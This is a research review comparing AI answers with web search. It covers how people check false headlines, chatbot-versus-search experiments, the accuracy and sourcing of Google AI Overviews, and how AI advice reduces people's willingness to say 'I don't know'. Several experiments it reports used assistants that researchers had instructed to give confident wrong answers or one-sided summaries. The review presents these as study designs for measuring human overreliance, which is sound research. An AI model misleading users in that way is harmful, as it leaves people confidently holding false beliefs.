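On these figures, 100 searches would give about 26 results pages with an unreliable site, and only 7 of those would come from a pasted headline or address. But people also borrow words from a headline when they write their own searches. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) measured how many words 765 of the recorded searches shared with the headline. People who ended up believing the false article had used more of its headline and kept doing so in later searches. Those who rejected it began with less overlap and moved further from the headline with each search. They also searched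 slightly more, 1.8 times on average against 1.5.

A starting claim can therefore shape the evidence people use to check it, even when they honestly try to check it. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because people may have doubts first and choose different words as a result.

Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to teach better search habits with tips. Each of 200 people checked one of four new false articles, with either one of four search tips or no tip on the screen. Among those told that people do better when they search in their own words, 55% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those who got no tip. The highest figure was 78%, among people given a tip about looking through all the results before writing a search. That may be worth following up, but each group had only about 40 people, and none of the tips significantly improved the quality of the results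 people got.

### How far the findings carry over

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, so its average effect depends heavily on how many of the stories are true. Suppose a person checks 100 stories, 90 of them true. On the first experiment's figures, searching would lead them to accept about 6.5 more true stories and 0.6 more false ones. The balance gets worse if they search only when a story looks suspicious, since more of those stories will be false. In the first experiment, searching also increased belief in true stories more when they came from low-quality sites (10.5 points) than when they came from mainstream sites (4.5 points), whose stories many people believed without searching.

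Some of the false stories were debatable. Agreement among the fact-checkers was fairly low, and searching did less harm on the articles where they agreed most. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments.

The articles were also new, and the pages available about a false story change over time. More than two years later, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write searches about 17 of the same articles. The sites returned averaged about 95 on NewsGuard's reliability scale, compared with 83 to 87 in the original searches. Bad pages may have disappeared or dropped in the rankings, but the difference may also be due to the model's searches using Bing instead of Google. A few months was evidently not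 long enough for such an improvement, given the result of Aslett and colleagues' third experiment.

Other studies found less harm from searching. Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023), in *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*, analysed 183 students in Italy and Switzerland who judged up to six headlines before and after searching. The true headlines were hard to believe, including one about prisoners tortured with the song "Baby Shark". After the search, the share of correct judgements rose from 19% to 88% for true headlines and fell from 96% to 80% for false ones, though the change in average ratings of false headlines was not significant. The students doubted nearly everything at first, so searching had little room to improve their judgements of false headlines. Well-known falsehoods attract rebuttals that a search can find, and in *COVID-19 misinformation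 on YouTube*, the 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, with the average score for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9.

Starting with a search without AI thus also leads to some errors. In the break-even calculation, b must be the accuracy people reach with real searches, including bad ones. It will be lower for a fresh rumour than for an old one.

None of these people were checking an AI answer. Whether the problem with search terms carries over probably depends on where the AI's error came from. If the model repeated a mistake from a web page, a search in the answer's words may bring up that same page, and the reader could mistake it for independent confirmation. If the model made something up, like the investment fund PGGB, there may be no page to find, and a reader who finds no trace of the fund has good reason to doubt the answer.

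## A chatbot or a search engine for the same task

In several experiments, researchers have randomly assigned people to use either an AI tool or a search engine for the same task. Such experiments can measure how fast people work, whether they get the right answer, or what they learn. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, someone can copy a right answer in a minute and learn nothing from it.

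### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, recruited 90 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers imagined running a delivery service in a city, where a car needs room for cargo but must be easy to park. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Each choice had one right answer, which depended on four measurements and a little arithmetic.

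One group used a plain search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, the most advanced OpenAI model available to outside developers when the experiment ran in spring 2023. The AI tool answered from what the model had learned in training, without searching the web. It gave no links and could not refer back to earlier questions.

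The first four pairs came from eight popular SUVs, and the AI tool usually got them right. The last pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. The model made this mistake on its own, but the researchers chose the car because of it, so the error was in effect planted.

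| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |

The AI tool roughly halved the time people took. They asked it fewer but more detailed questions, often naming both cars and both measurements at once. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on the first four pairs. The search group needed fewer than four queries because the links often led to web pages that already compared the cars.

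Nobody caught the error, although 47% of the tool's users chose the right car. Spatharioti and colleagues checked what the tool had told each of its 51 users about the last pair. The 24 who chose the right car had all received accurate answers, and the 27 who received wrong ones all chose the wrong car. None of them asked again about a particular car or measurement after a wrong answer.

Among people who made a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the researchers' question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who made four or more queries got accurate answers. As with the headlines that people pasted into Google, the wording of the question affected the answer they had to judge.

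Both groups later rated their results as about equally reliable (p = 0.91), so people who had just made a mistake because of the tool were evidently unaware of it. The AI group enjoyed the task much more, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the other group.

Workers were likely to accept the wrong answer because it came after four that were mostly right and the tool offered no source to check. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, also notes that workers received a flat $4 with no bonus for accuracy. Some may even have thought their job was to pass on the tool's answer. A person spending their own money on a car would have more reason to check.

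The search group was already right more than 90% of the time, so the AI tool could improve little except speed. Even if the AI tool's three-point lead on the first four pairs was real, the break-even calculation implies that its users would do worse overall if more than about 6% of questions were like the 4Runner one.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check. All 120 new workers used an AI tool to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw plain answers. Another saw each measurement highlighted in green if the model's confidence in it was high and in red if it was low. A third saw only the red highlights.

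The highlighting used the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next pieces of text. For "47.2", the software used the probability of "47". For numbers below 1, such as 0.248, it used the probability of the digits after the decimal point. A probability above 50% counted as high confidence and anything else as low. These probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5, so the researchers switched to the older GPT-3. Accuracy figures from the two experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

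The third pair was the difficult one this time. Out of participants' view, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about this pair. That first answer was therefore likely to contain an error shown in red, and anyone who asked again would probably get the right figure.

On the third pair, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green highlighting and 53% of those who saw only red. Both improvements were statistically significant. People who saw plain answers averaged 2.2 queries on this pair, compared with 3.6 for those who saw red and green and 3.0 for those who saw only red.

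The highlighting mostly prompted follow-up questions where they were needed. Without it, 19 people opened with a full comparison question on both the second and third pairs. All 19 were right on the second pair and wrong on the third, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up on either. With highlighting, 5 of the 24 people who opened that way on the second pair followed up. On the third pair, 15 of 31 did, so about half still asked nothing more.

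Highlighting slowed people down somewhat, mostly on the third pair. It did not significantly change how reliable they thought the tool was, but people who saw it were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources.

The test was favourable because the researchers chose an error that the model made with low confidence, so the red appeared in the right place. A mistake made with high confidence would have appeared in green, and might have been more convincing than plain text. The probability of a piece of text is also not the probability that a statement is true, and Spatharioti and colleagues warn that training a model on people's preferences can make the two diverge further. In ordinary use, asking again may produce the same mistake. The experiment is good evidence that many people will act on a clear warning, whether it is a colour or, as in other studies, a phrase such as "I'm not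 sure", but it does not show that warnings can be made to appear reliably next to errors.

### What people learn

People can choose the right car without gaining lasting knowledge of cars. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) studied what people learn about a subject. In seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice on it.

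*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and read up on it with either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT may give different facts as well as a different format, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

In the second experiment, 1,979 people each typed one query and got results the researchers had prepared in advance. Everyone got the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment instead kept the company the same, comparing Google's ordinary links with its AI Overview on healthier living.

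People who learned from AI summaries spent less time reading and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice. According to the press release reprinted in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025), their advice was shorter, referred to fewer facts and was more like other participants' advice. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice from AI users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The difference in depth remained when the AI summaries came with live web links.

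Melumad and Yun think links lead to deeper knowledge because readers have to find and combine the useful parts themselves, whereas a summary has already done this for them. The experiment with identical facts supports this, since the format alone made a difference.

Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* lists the measures behind "shallower" as participants' own reports, human judges' ratings and software that analysed the text. None of these tests what a person knows. Advice depends on effort as well as knowledge, and Hedrih notes that payment did not depend on the quality of the advice, so someone who learned plenty may still have written only a few lines. People who read similar summaries will also tend to give similar advice, even if each of them understood what they read. Short advice can be correct, so these results do not establish that AI users ended up with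 more false beliefs.

The time people spent matters too. A summary that teaches somewhat less in much less time may suit someone who only wants to know when to plant tomatoes. A keen learner could even be better off if they used the time saved to read further, but participants mostly seem to have stopped there.

In *Learning by Chatting*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked participants to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI Overviews turned off. On a final test scored out of 17, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 and the Google group 12.9. The reported p-value of 0.069 fits a one-sided test, which checks only whether ChatGPT users did worse. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.14.

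The experiment is weak evidence. Each group began with 40 people, but only 14 finished in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group, partly because the researchers removed people who kept submitting poor diary entries. The two groups that remained may have differed in motivation as well as in the tool they used.

The results on individual questions are more suggestive. In the Google group, 95% interpreted a nutrition label correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group. The two groups had done about equally well on this question before the experiment. Several ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had not seen examples of real labels. Mittal and colleagues analyzed many questions separately, so one or two such differences could arise by chance, but the lack of examples is a plausible cause of this one.

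In their diaries, ChatGPT users also described checking something against another source less often than Google users did (3% of entries, compared with 19%). Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 31% of entries, while ChatGPT users never mentioned it. Nearly half of the ChatGPT entries described taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan or a grocery list, compared with 6% of the Google entries. People who wanted a meal plan may have been happy with that, and the writer ended up satisfied in about 88% of entries in both groups.

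Other experiments have found no such gap. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of political knowledge in the US and the UK, in which people who used chatbots learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google. A chatbot's summary may be good enough for learning political facts and less good for learning how to read a label or plant a garden, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

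### Finding facts in videos

Møller and colleagues ran their own experiment on a task where checking is slow. They asked 917 people in the US and the UK nine questions each, such as how old a suspect in the 2025 Louvre robbery was. The answers appeared somewhere in a set of YouTube videos, which were less than a minute long for some participants and one to five minutes long for others.

A control group had only the videos. A second group could also question an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. A third group had an assistant that worked normally for the first two rounds of three questions, then gave wrong answers about 90% of the time in the last round. For that round, the researchers instructed it to be confident and specific, and to mention real moments from the videos.

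People often skipped the part of a video that contained the answer, so Møller and colleagues reported accuracy separately for people who watched that part and people who did not. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people in the control group who also watched or also skipped that part.

| | Working assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos, watched | +3 | −9 |
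| Short videos, not watched | +27 | −29 |
| Long videos, watched | +7 | −5 |
| Long videos, not watched | +35 | −32 |

The study's most striking results are for people who had not watched the video, but these don't measure the effect of giving people an assistant, because Møller and colleagues assigned the assistant at random while people chose whether to watch. People who skip the video without an assistant are mostly guessing or relying on memory, while those who have one can use it to get the answer.

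People with a working assistant were also less likely to watch the relevant part of the video. On long videos, they watched it for about 38% of questions, compared with 72% in the control group. On short videos, the figures were 54% and 79%. Allowing for this, the working assistant raised overall accuracy by about 12 points on long videos and only about 1 point on short ones. The misleading assistant lowered it by 25 to 35 points on both. These are rough estimates, but they agree with the paper's regression, in which the benefit came mainly from long videos.

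The time saved followed the same pattern. By the third round, people with a working assistant finished 15% sooner than the control group on short videos and 37% sooner on long ones. When the assistant misled them, people with short videos were 1.5% slower than the control group. Those with long videos still finished 24% sooner, but many gave wrong answers.

Some people became suspicious. On short videos, people in the misleading round asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 16% of answers, compared with 8% among people whose assistant still worked. On long videos, the difference was smaller, at 14% compared with 10%, perhaps because checking took longer. People relied on the misleading assistant alone for about half the questions on these videos.

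Their average confidence ratings stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. People who had not watched the relevant part were slightly less confident than those who had, but a misleading assistant made almost no further difference. In that round, only about 20% of the answers from people who had not watched were right.

Møller and colleagues stress that these losses came after the assistant had earned people's trust over two rounds. These losses therefore don't show how people would treat an assistant that made mistakes from the start. The instruction to sound confident and cite real moments may also have made these errors harder to spot than ordinary ones, such as the self-contradictory explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment.

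### What better models change

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are far behind current models, and a tool that can look up a car's specifications would probably get the 4Runner's right. The normal rounds of the video experiment give a more realistic error rate, since the researchers wanted correct answers there. Even with the videos to work from, Gemini 3 Flash gave accurate information only 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the round and the length of the videos. Newer models should do better. Error rates also vary by subject, and *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about well-established science.

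Reducing the number of errors does not by itself make people better at catching the rest. In 2023, all 27 people who got a wrong answer about the 4Runner pair accepted it, and in the 2026 experiment, most people who relied on the misleading assistant were also wrong. The tasks are too different to tell whether people became more or less careful between the two studies.

A more accurate tool may lead people to check less. People with a working assistant and long videos answered 37% of questions using only the assistant in the first round and 59% in the third. Tiredness or practice with the interface may explain some of this rise, since the control group also watched slightly less in later rounds, but its decline was only about three points.

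## Google's AI Overviews: what people click and believe

Most people who read an AI Overview typed a search into Google and got a summary above the results, without choosing to ask an AI system anything. Google made these summaries a default part of search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025.

Overviews appear most often when someone asks a question. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Google showed an overview for 65% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. Many of the other searches were probably names of teams or celebrities, since half of all searches were about sport.

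### How many searches end there

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effects of AI Overviews by removing them for some participants. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every overview and moved the results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query.

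Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have altered their behaviour because they knew what the study was about. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone who couldn't see it, which let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kinds of searches in both groups.

In Agarwal and Sen's April 2026 draft, people clicked ordinary links to other websites 0.38 times per search when they saw an overview, and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. In the revised analysis, they put the fall at 39.8%. They also found a 34.5% rise in "zero-click" searches, in which a person opens none of these links. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

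The 34.5% rise is a relative increase in the share of searches that ended without a click. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that this share was 73% when people saw the overview and 54% when they did not. The overview therefore replaces a website visit in about 19 of every 100 searches that trigger one, rather than in a third of them. Of the rest, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway and 27 still lead to a website. Over two weeks, people who couldn't see overviews made about 7.6 more website visits each, or roughly one more every other day.

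PPC Land reports that people who couldn't see overviews returned to the results, left within ten seconds and stayed on pages about as much as people who could. Google has argued that the clicks people still make after reading an overview are of higher quality, but if overviews mostly prevented idle clicks, people who couldn't see them should have made more short, fruitless visits. Overviews therefore probably replace some visits in which people would have read something.

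The overviews reduced clicks more among people who said at the start that they were comfortable using AI tools than among people who were less comfortable. Trust in AI-generated information made no significant difference to the size of the reduction. Even people who expressed low trust clicked less when an overview was there.

Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search with an overview at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Position may not be the cause, because Google may put an overview lower down when people are likely to want a website anyway. Agarwal and Sen point out that only random placement could separate the two explanations.

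### Satisfaction, and a chatbot for every search

People were no less satisfied without the overviews. People with and without them rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews reduce visits to websites without measurably improving users' experience.

This is good evidence that people don't much miss the overviews, but weaker evidence that they gain nothing from them, because the survey asked about Google as a whole and only about 41% of searches triggered an overview. Someone could save a little time on some searches, or get a wrong answer, without changing how they rate Google. In the shopping experiment, the people who chose the wrong car still found their tool reliable.

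Many more people dropped out of the AI Mode group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one to get around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on the five-point scale. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the true drop in satisfaction may be larger.

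These results are weak evidence about people who choose AI Mode, because the extension sent every search there. That included the 18% of searches by people who only wanted to reach a particular website, which is awkward to do with a chatbot.

### Who follows the links

Overviews come with links to their sources, but people rarely click them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a link in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

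They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The researchers counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, so the end of a session doesn't necessarily mean the person had stopped looking for an answer.

This study was observational, and searches that trigger an overview may need fewer clicks anyway. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the person and for the length and wording of the search. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen different pages from those in the data. They also counted only the first three links in each overview, so the true click rate is probably somewhat above 1%.

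Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks in their experiment. That is about 3 clicks per 100 overviews if they counted only clicks on pages with an overview, and about 10 if they counted clicks on every page. Both rates are higher than on Wikipedia, where readers click a reference in 0.29% of page views. But more of the clicks from overviews may come from people who want to read on, because an overview averages a few hundred words at most, while Wikipedia's readers already have a whole article.

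The overviews reduce the number of people who reach Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google introduced overviews in the United States in May 2024 but had not introduced them in Germany or France by December, when the data end. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, which the researchers estimate is about 100 million fewer visits a month. These figures come from the paper's October 2026 revision and replace an estimate of about 15% that other papers still quote.

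The 5% fall is compatible with the much larger 40% fall in the browser experiment. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if overviews affected only American readers, search visits from those readers fell by about 13%. Overviews would cause a fall of that size if they appeared on about a third of the relevant searches and cut clicks by 40% each time.

The Wikipedia estimate is less secure than the experimental one because it assumes that, without the launch, traffic in the three languages would have moved in parallel. The researchers tested how much the result depends on this assumption by allowing the traffic trends to diverge after the launch. The fall remained statistically significant with divergences of up to 40% of the largest one before the launch for German, and up to 35% for French.

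### What a missing click means

None of these studies measured whether people checked the overviews' answers. People open a page mainly to get an answer when there is no overview to give them one, so when there is an overview, some of the remaining clicks may be checks. Checks could therefore have increased while total clicks fell.

People can also check an overview without clicking, because the ordinary results are just below it. The Miami Herald describes a user who was surprised to find a *Daily Mail* article about Hulk Hogan's death below an overview that the article contradicted. A click log would record nothing whether that user had stopped there or had believed the overview and left.

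The researchers also did not record what people believed after their searches. Someone who skips a website may have missed a correction or only some advertisements. To find out which, researchers would have to ask people what they believe and preferably compare their answers with the correct one.

### How far a summary moves opinions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, asked 2,004 US participants for their opinions after each had read a mock page of search results on raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, placed at random at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the results,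 with instructions to mention only benefits or only harms.

The table shows how far people's answers moved towards the summary's side, in points on six-point scales. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant.

| | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Benefits: top vs middle | Harms: top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.15 | 0.26* |
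| Intention to consume it | 0.15 | 0.35* | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 | 0.34* | −0.03 | 0.10 |

A one-sided summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but clear effect similar in size to that of featured snippets on debated topics. Only summaries about harms reliably shifted people's intentions and policy views as well.

The summaries contained only information already in the results, so new facts can't explain the shift. People may have taken the summary as a fair verdict on mixed results. That would be reasonable if search summaries are usually fair, but these were deliberately slanted. Alternatively, reading one side's points twice may have made them more persuasive. The experiment didn't include a balanced summary, which might have produced no average shift.

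Xu and colleagues expected a summary at the top to act as an anchor and have more influence than one in the middle. It had only slightly more influence on attitudes. The partial eta squared was 0.052 for having a summary at all and 0.004 for its position, where 0.01 counts as a small effect. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

The table's figures imply that a summary at the top moved attitudes by about 0.5 points and one in the middle by about 0.3, so most of the influence remained when the summary didn't come first. Some of the difference may also be due to people who stopped reading before they reached the middle, an effect unrelated to anchoring. The direct evidence that overviews anchor people through their position is weak.

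That leaves open whether reading an answer first anchors people in other ways. Participants gave their opinions after seeing the whole page and did no research of their own. The pages were static, the web addresses were invented, and people could not click anything or choose what to search for. On a real results page, a summary halfway down might have much less influence because fewer people would scroll to it.

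Benefits summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. But participants answered the questions about their knowledge and trust after reading the page, so being persuaded by the summary might have led some to report more trust in AI.

### A wrong overview on a medical question

The opinions in that experiment couldn't be scored as right or wrong. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to measure whether people ended up with the right answer. Each of 261 people got a medical question about antioxidants, melatonin or traction, taken from the earlier featured-snippet experiment. This time people could search in their own words and open any page.

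One group had ordinary search results. A second group also had an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer to the medical question. A third group had the same overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but would not answer the question.

| | Right answer | Opened at least one result | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
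| Wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| Wrong overview and coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

The wrong overview lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points, and people who saw it were as confident as people who didn't. It also kept some people from opening any page. Across all three groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open pages and to get the answer right, so opening a page may not explain the whole gap.

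In an earlier experiment with similar questions, a wrong featured snippet cut accuracy to 32%, but participants could not open the results. Being able to look further may have reduced the harm here, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The coaching chatbot didn't clearly help. People who used it were more accurate than those who saw only the wrong overview, but less accurate than those who saw ordinary results, and the study was too small to conclude much from either difference. People spent about three minutes talking to the chatbot and then opened fewer pages. Several complained that it kept asking questions when they wanted an answer.

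The harm the overview did probably depended on what else people knew or could see. Only 9 of the 85 people with the melatonin question got it wrong, although about two-thirds of them would have had the misleading overview. Most people gave the wrong answer for antioxidants and traction. The right answer to both questions is no, but search results that said only "yes" were about twice as common as results that said only "no", so a reader who scrolled down to check the wrong overview would often have found support for it.

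The experiment had no group with a correct overview, so it can't show whether people do better with overviews on average. The break-even formula gives a rough idea, with b at 65.9% and r at 43.2%. If people with a correct overview were right 75% of the time, as they were with a correct snippet, overviews would have to be right 71% of the time to be worth having on these questions. If people with a correct overview were right 95% of the time, that threshold would fall to 44%.

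### How often overviews are right

Oumi, an AI company, tested overviews for *The New York Times* with more than 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI had written to be difficult. In early 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 was generating the overviews, about 91% of the overviews that Oumi could assess contained the right answer. That is above both break-even figures, but those figures came from medical questions with misleading search results, where overviews may well do worse. A Google spokesperson objected that the test questions don't resemble what people search for and that some of the official answers are wrong.

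Health questions written like messages to a doctor are harder for AI Overviews to answer. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 such questions into Google in September 2026 and received an overview for 96.4%. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. The overviews scored 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness.

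An overview loses points for leaving out something the physicians wanted as well as for getting something wrong, and in about 280 words it leaves out a lot. These scores therefore don't mean that 46% of the statements were false. More worryingly, on questions for which physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made such a claim.

### Whether the cited pages back them up

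Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Two people then checked a sample of 100 verdicts, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 98.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
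| Looser support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Nothing on the point | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around it) |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page had 2023) |

The cited pages did not properly support 11.0% of claims (the last three rows combined). A typical overview makes about 13 claims, so many overviews contain at least one such claim. Only 42% of overviews had full support for every claim.

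The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers couldn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social media sites, which some overviews cite. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Coachella tickets may well be on sale at AXS even if none of the cited pages mention it. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the pages supported only 48% of claims. Google takes its forecasts from a live feed, and the weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, so an overview could have given the right temperature and still failed the test. A claim can also be fully supported but false if the overview accurately repeats an error from a web page.

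In Oumi's test, about 91% of overviews had the right answer, but only 39% had the right answer and full support for everything else they stated. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose, but so did the share of right answers without full support, which went from 37% to 56% according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

The three audits give very different rates of support, partly because they tested different searches and partly because they defined support differently.

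| Audit | Searches | Text checked | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Trending topics, half of them sport | Full text of all the pages the overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Only the passages Google had linked to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Pages cited for that statement | 57% of cited statements |

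Oumi's method was strict, since it counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues had already corrected their figure for their software's tendency to miss support that human readers could see. The figure leaves out statements with no citation, and uncited factual statements made up a further 21% of everything in the overviews.

Agnoli and colleagues found that 18% of overviews on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, cited no sources, compared with 6% on low-risk ones. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview cited sources but advised keeping the child awake, which none of them recommended.

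In the study, overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy. A reader who confirms that a link matches a sentence therefore learns little about whether the overview as a whole is good medical advice. This finding is tentative because both measurements were rough. The software and human readers disagreed on 19 of 100 statements, and such errors can hide a real relationship between support and accuracy.

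Missing support still matters to readers who want to check a claim. If the linked page doesn't mention it, they have to search again, give up or trust the overview.

The links in AI Overviews also don't reliably lead to better sources than the ordinary results do. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. But on searches where they could score the top result, that result averaged 0.78 and the overview's sources averaged 0.74. The top result also lost the most visits in the browser experiment. People clicked it in about 12 of every 100 searches when an overview appeared above it, compared with 23 when none did.

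## What people do when the AI answer is wrong

Most of the experiments described so far made people choose an answer, so they could not show whether AI replaces doubt with false belief. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people suspend judgement by saying "I don't know" instead of answering, and measured how often they did.

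The researchers recruited 3,132 people online for five experiments and asked them all the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* and what pet Asenath has in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. People seldom write about such details, so language models tend to invent an answer. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of the questions wrong. Asenath has a cat, but the model's answers included a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

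In the first experiment, 314 people answered the questions, some of them with a button for asking the model. People without the button suspended judgement on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who had it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and stored answers. The figures were then 44% and 3%. Blank replies and random typing also counted as suspending judgement, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

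### More answers, fewer of them right

In the second experiment, 812 people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. They got 28% of the questions right without AI and 10% with it.

They suspended judgement on 17% of questions without AI and 1% with it, while wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Roughly half of the extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", and the other half replaced a right answer. The 17% is lower than in the other experiments, perhaps because being asked for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess.

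The last experiment, with 853 people, is the closest to starting research from an AI answer, because the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it. Some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", and the screen reminded them of this at every question.

| Last experiment | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
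|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The 7% in the second row is about what people would score by copying every AI answer. The researchers had stored three AI answers to each question, 18 in all. One counted as right (a green turtle), and markers may have accepted part of another (white football shirts with blue trim), so someone who copied whichever answer appeared would average 6% to 11%.

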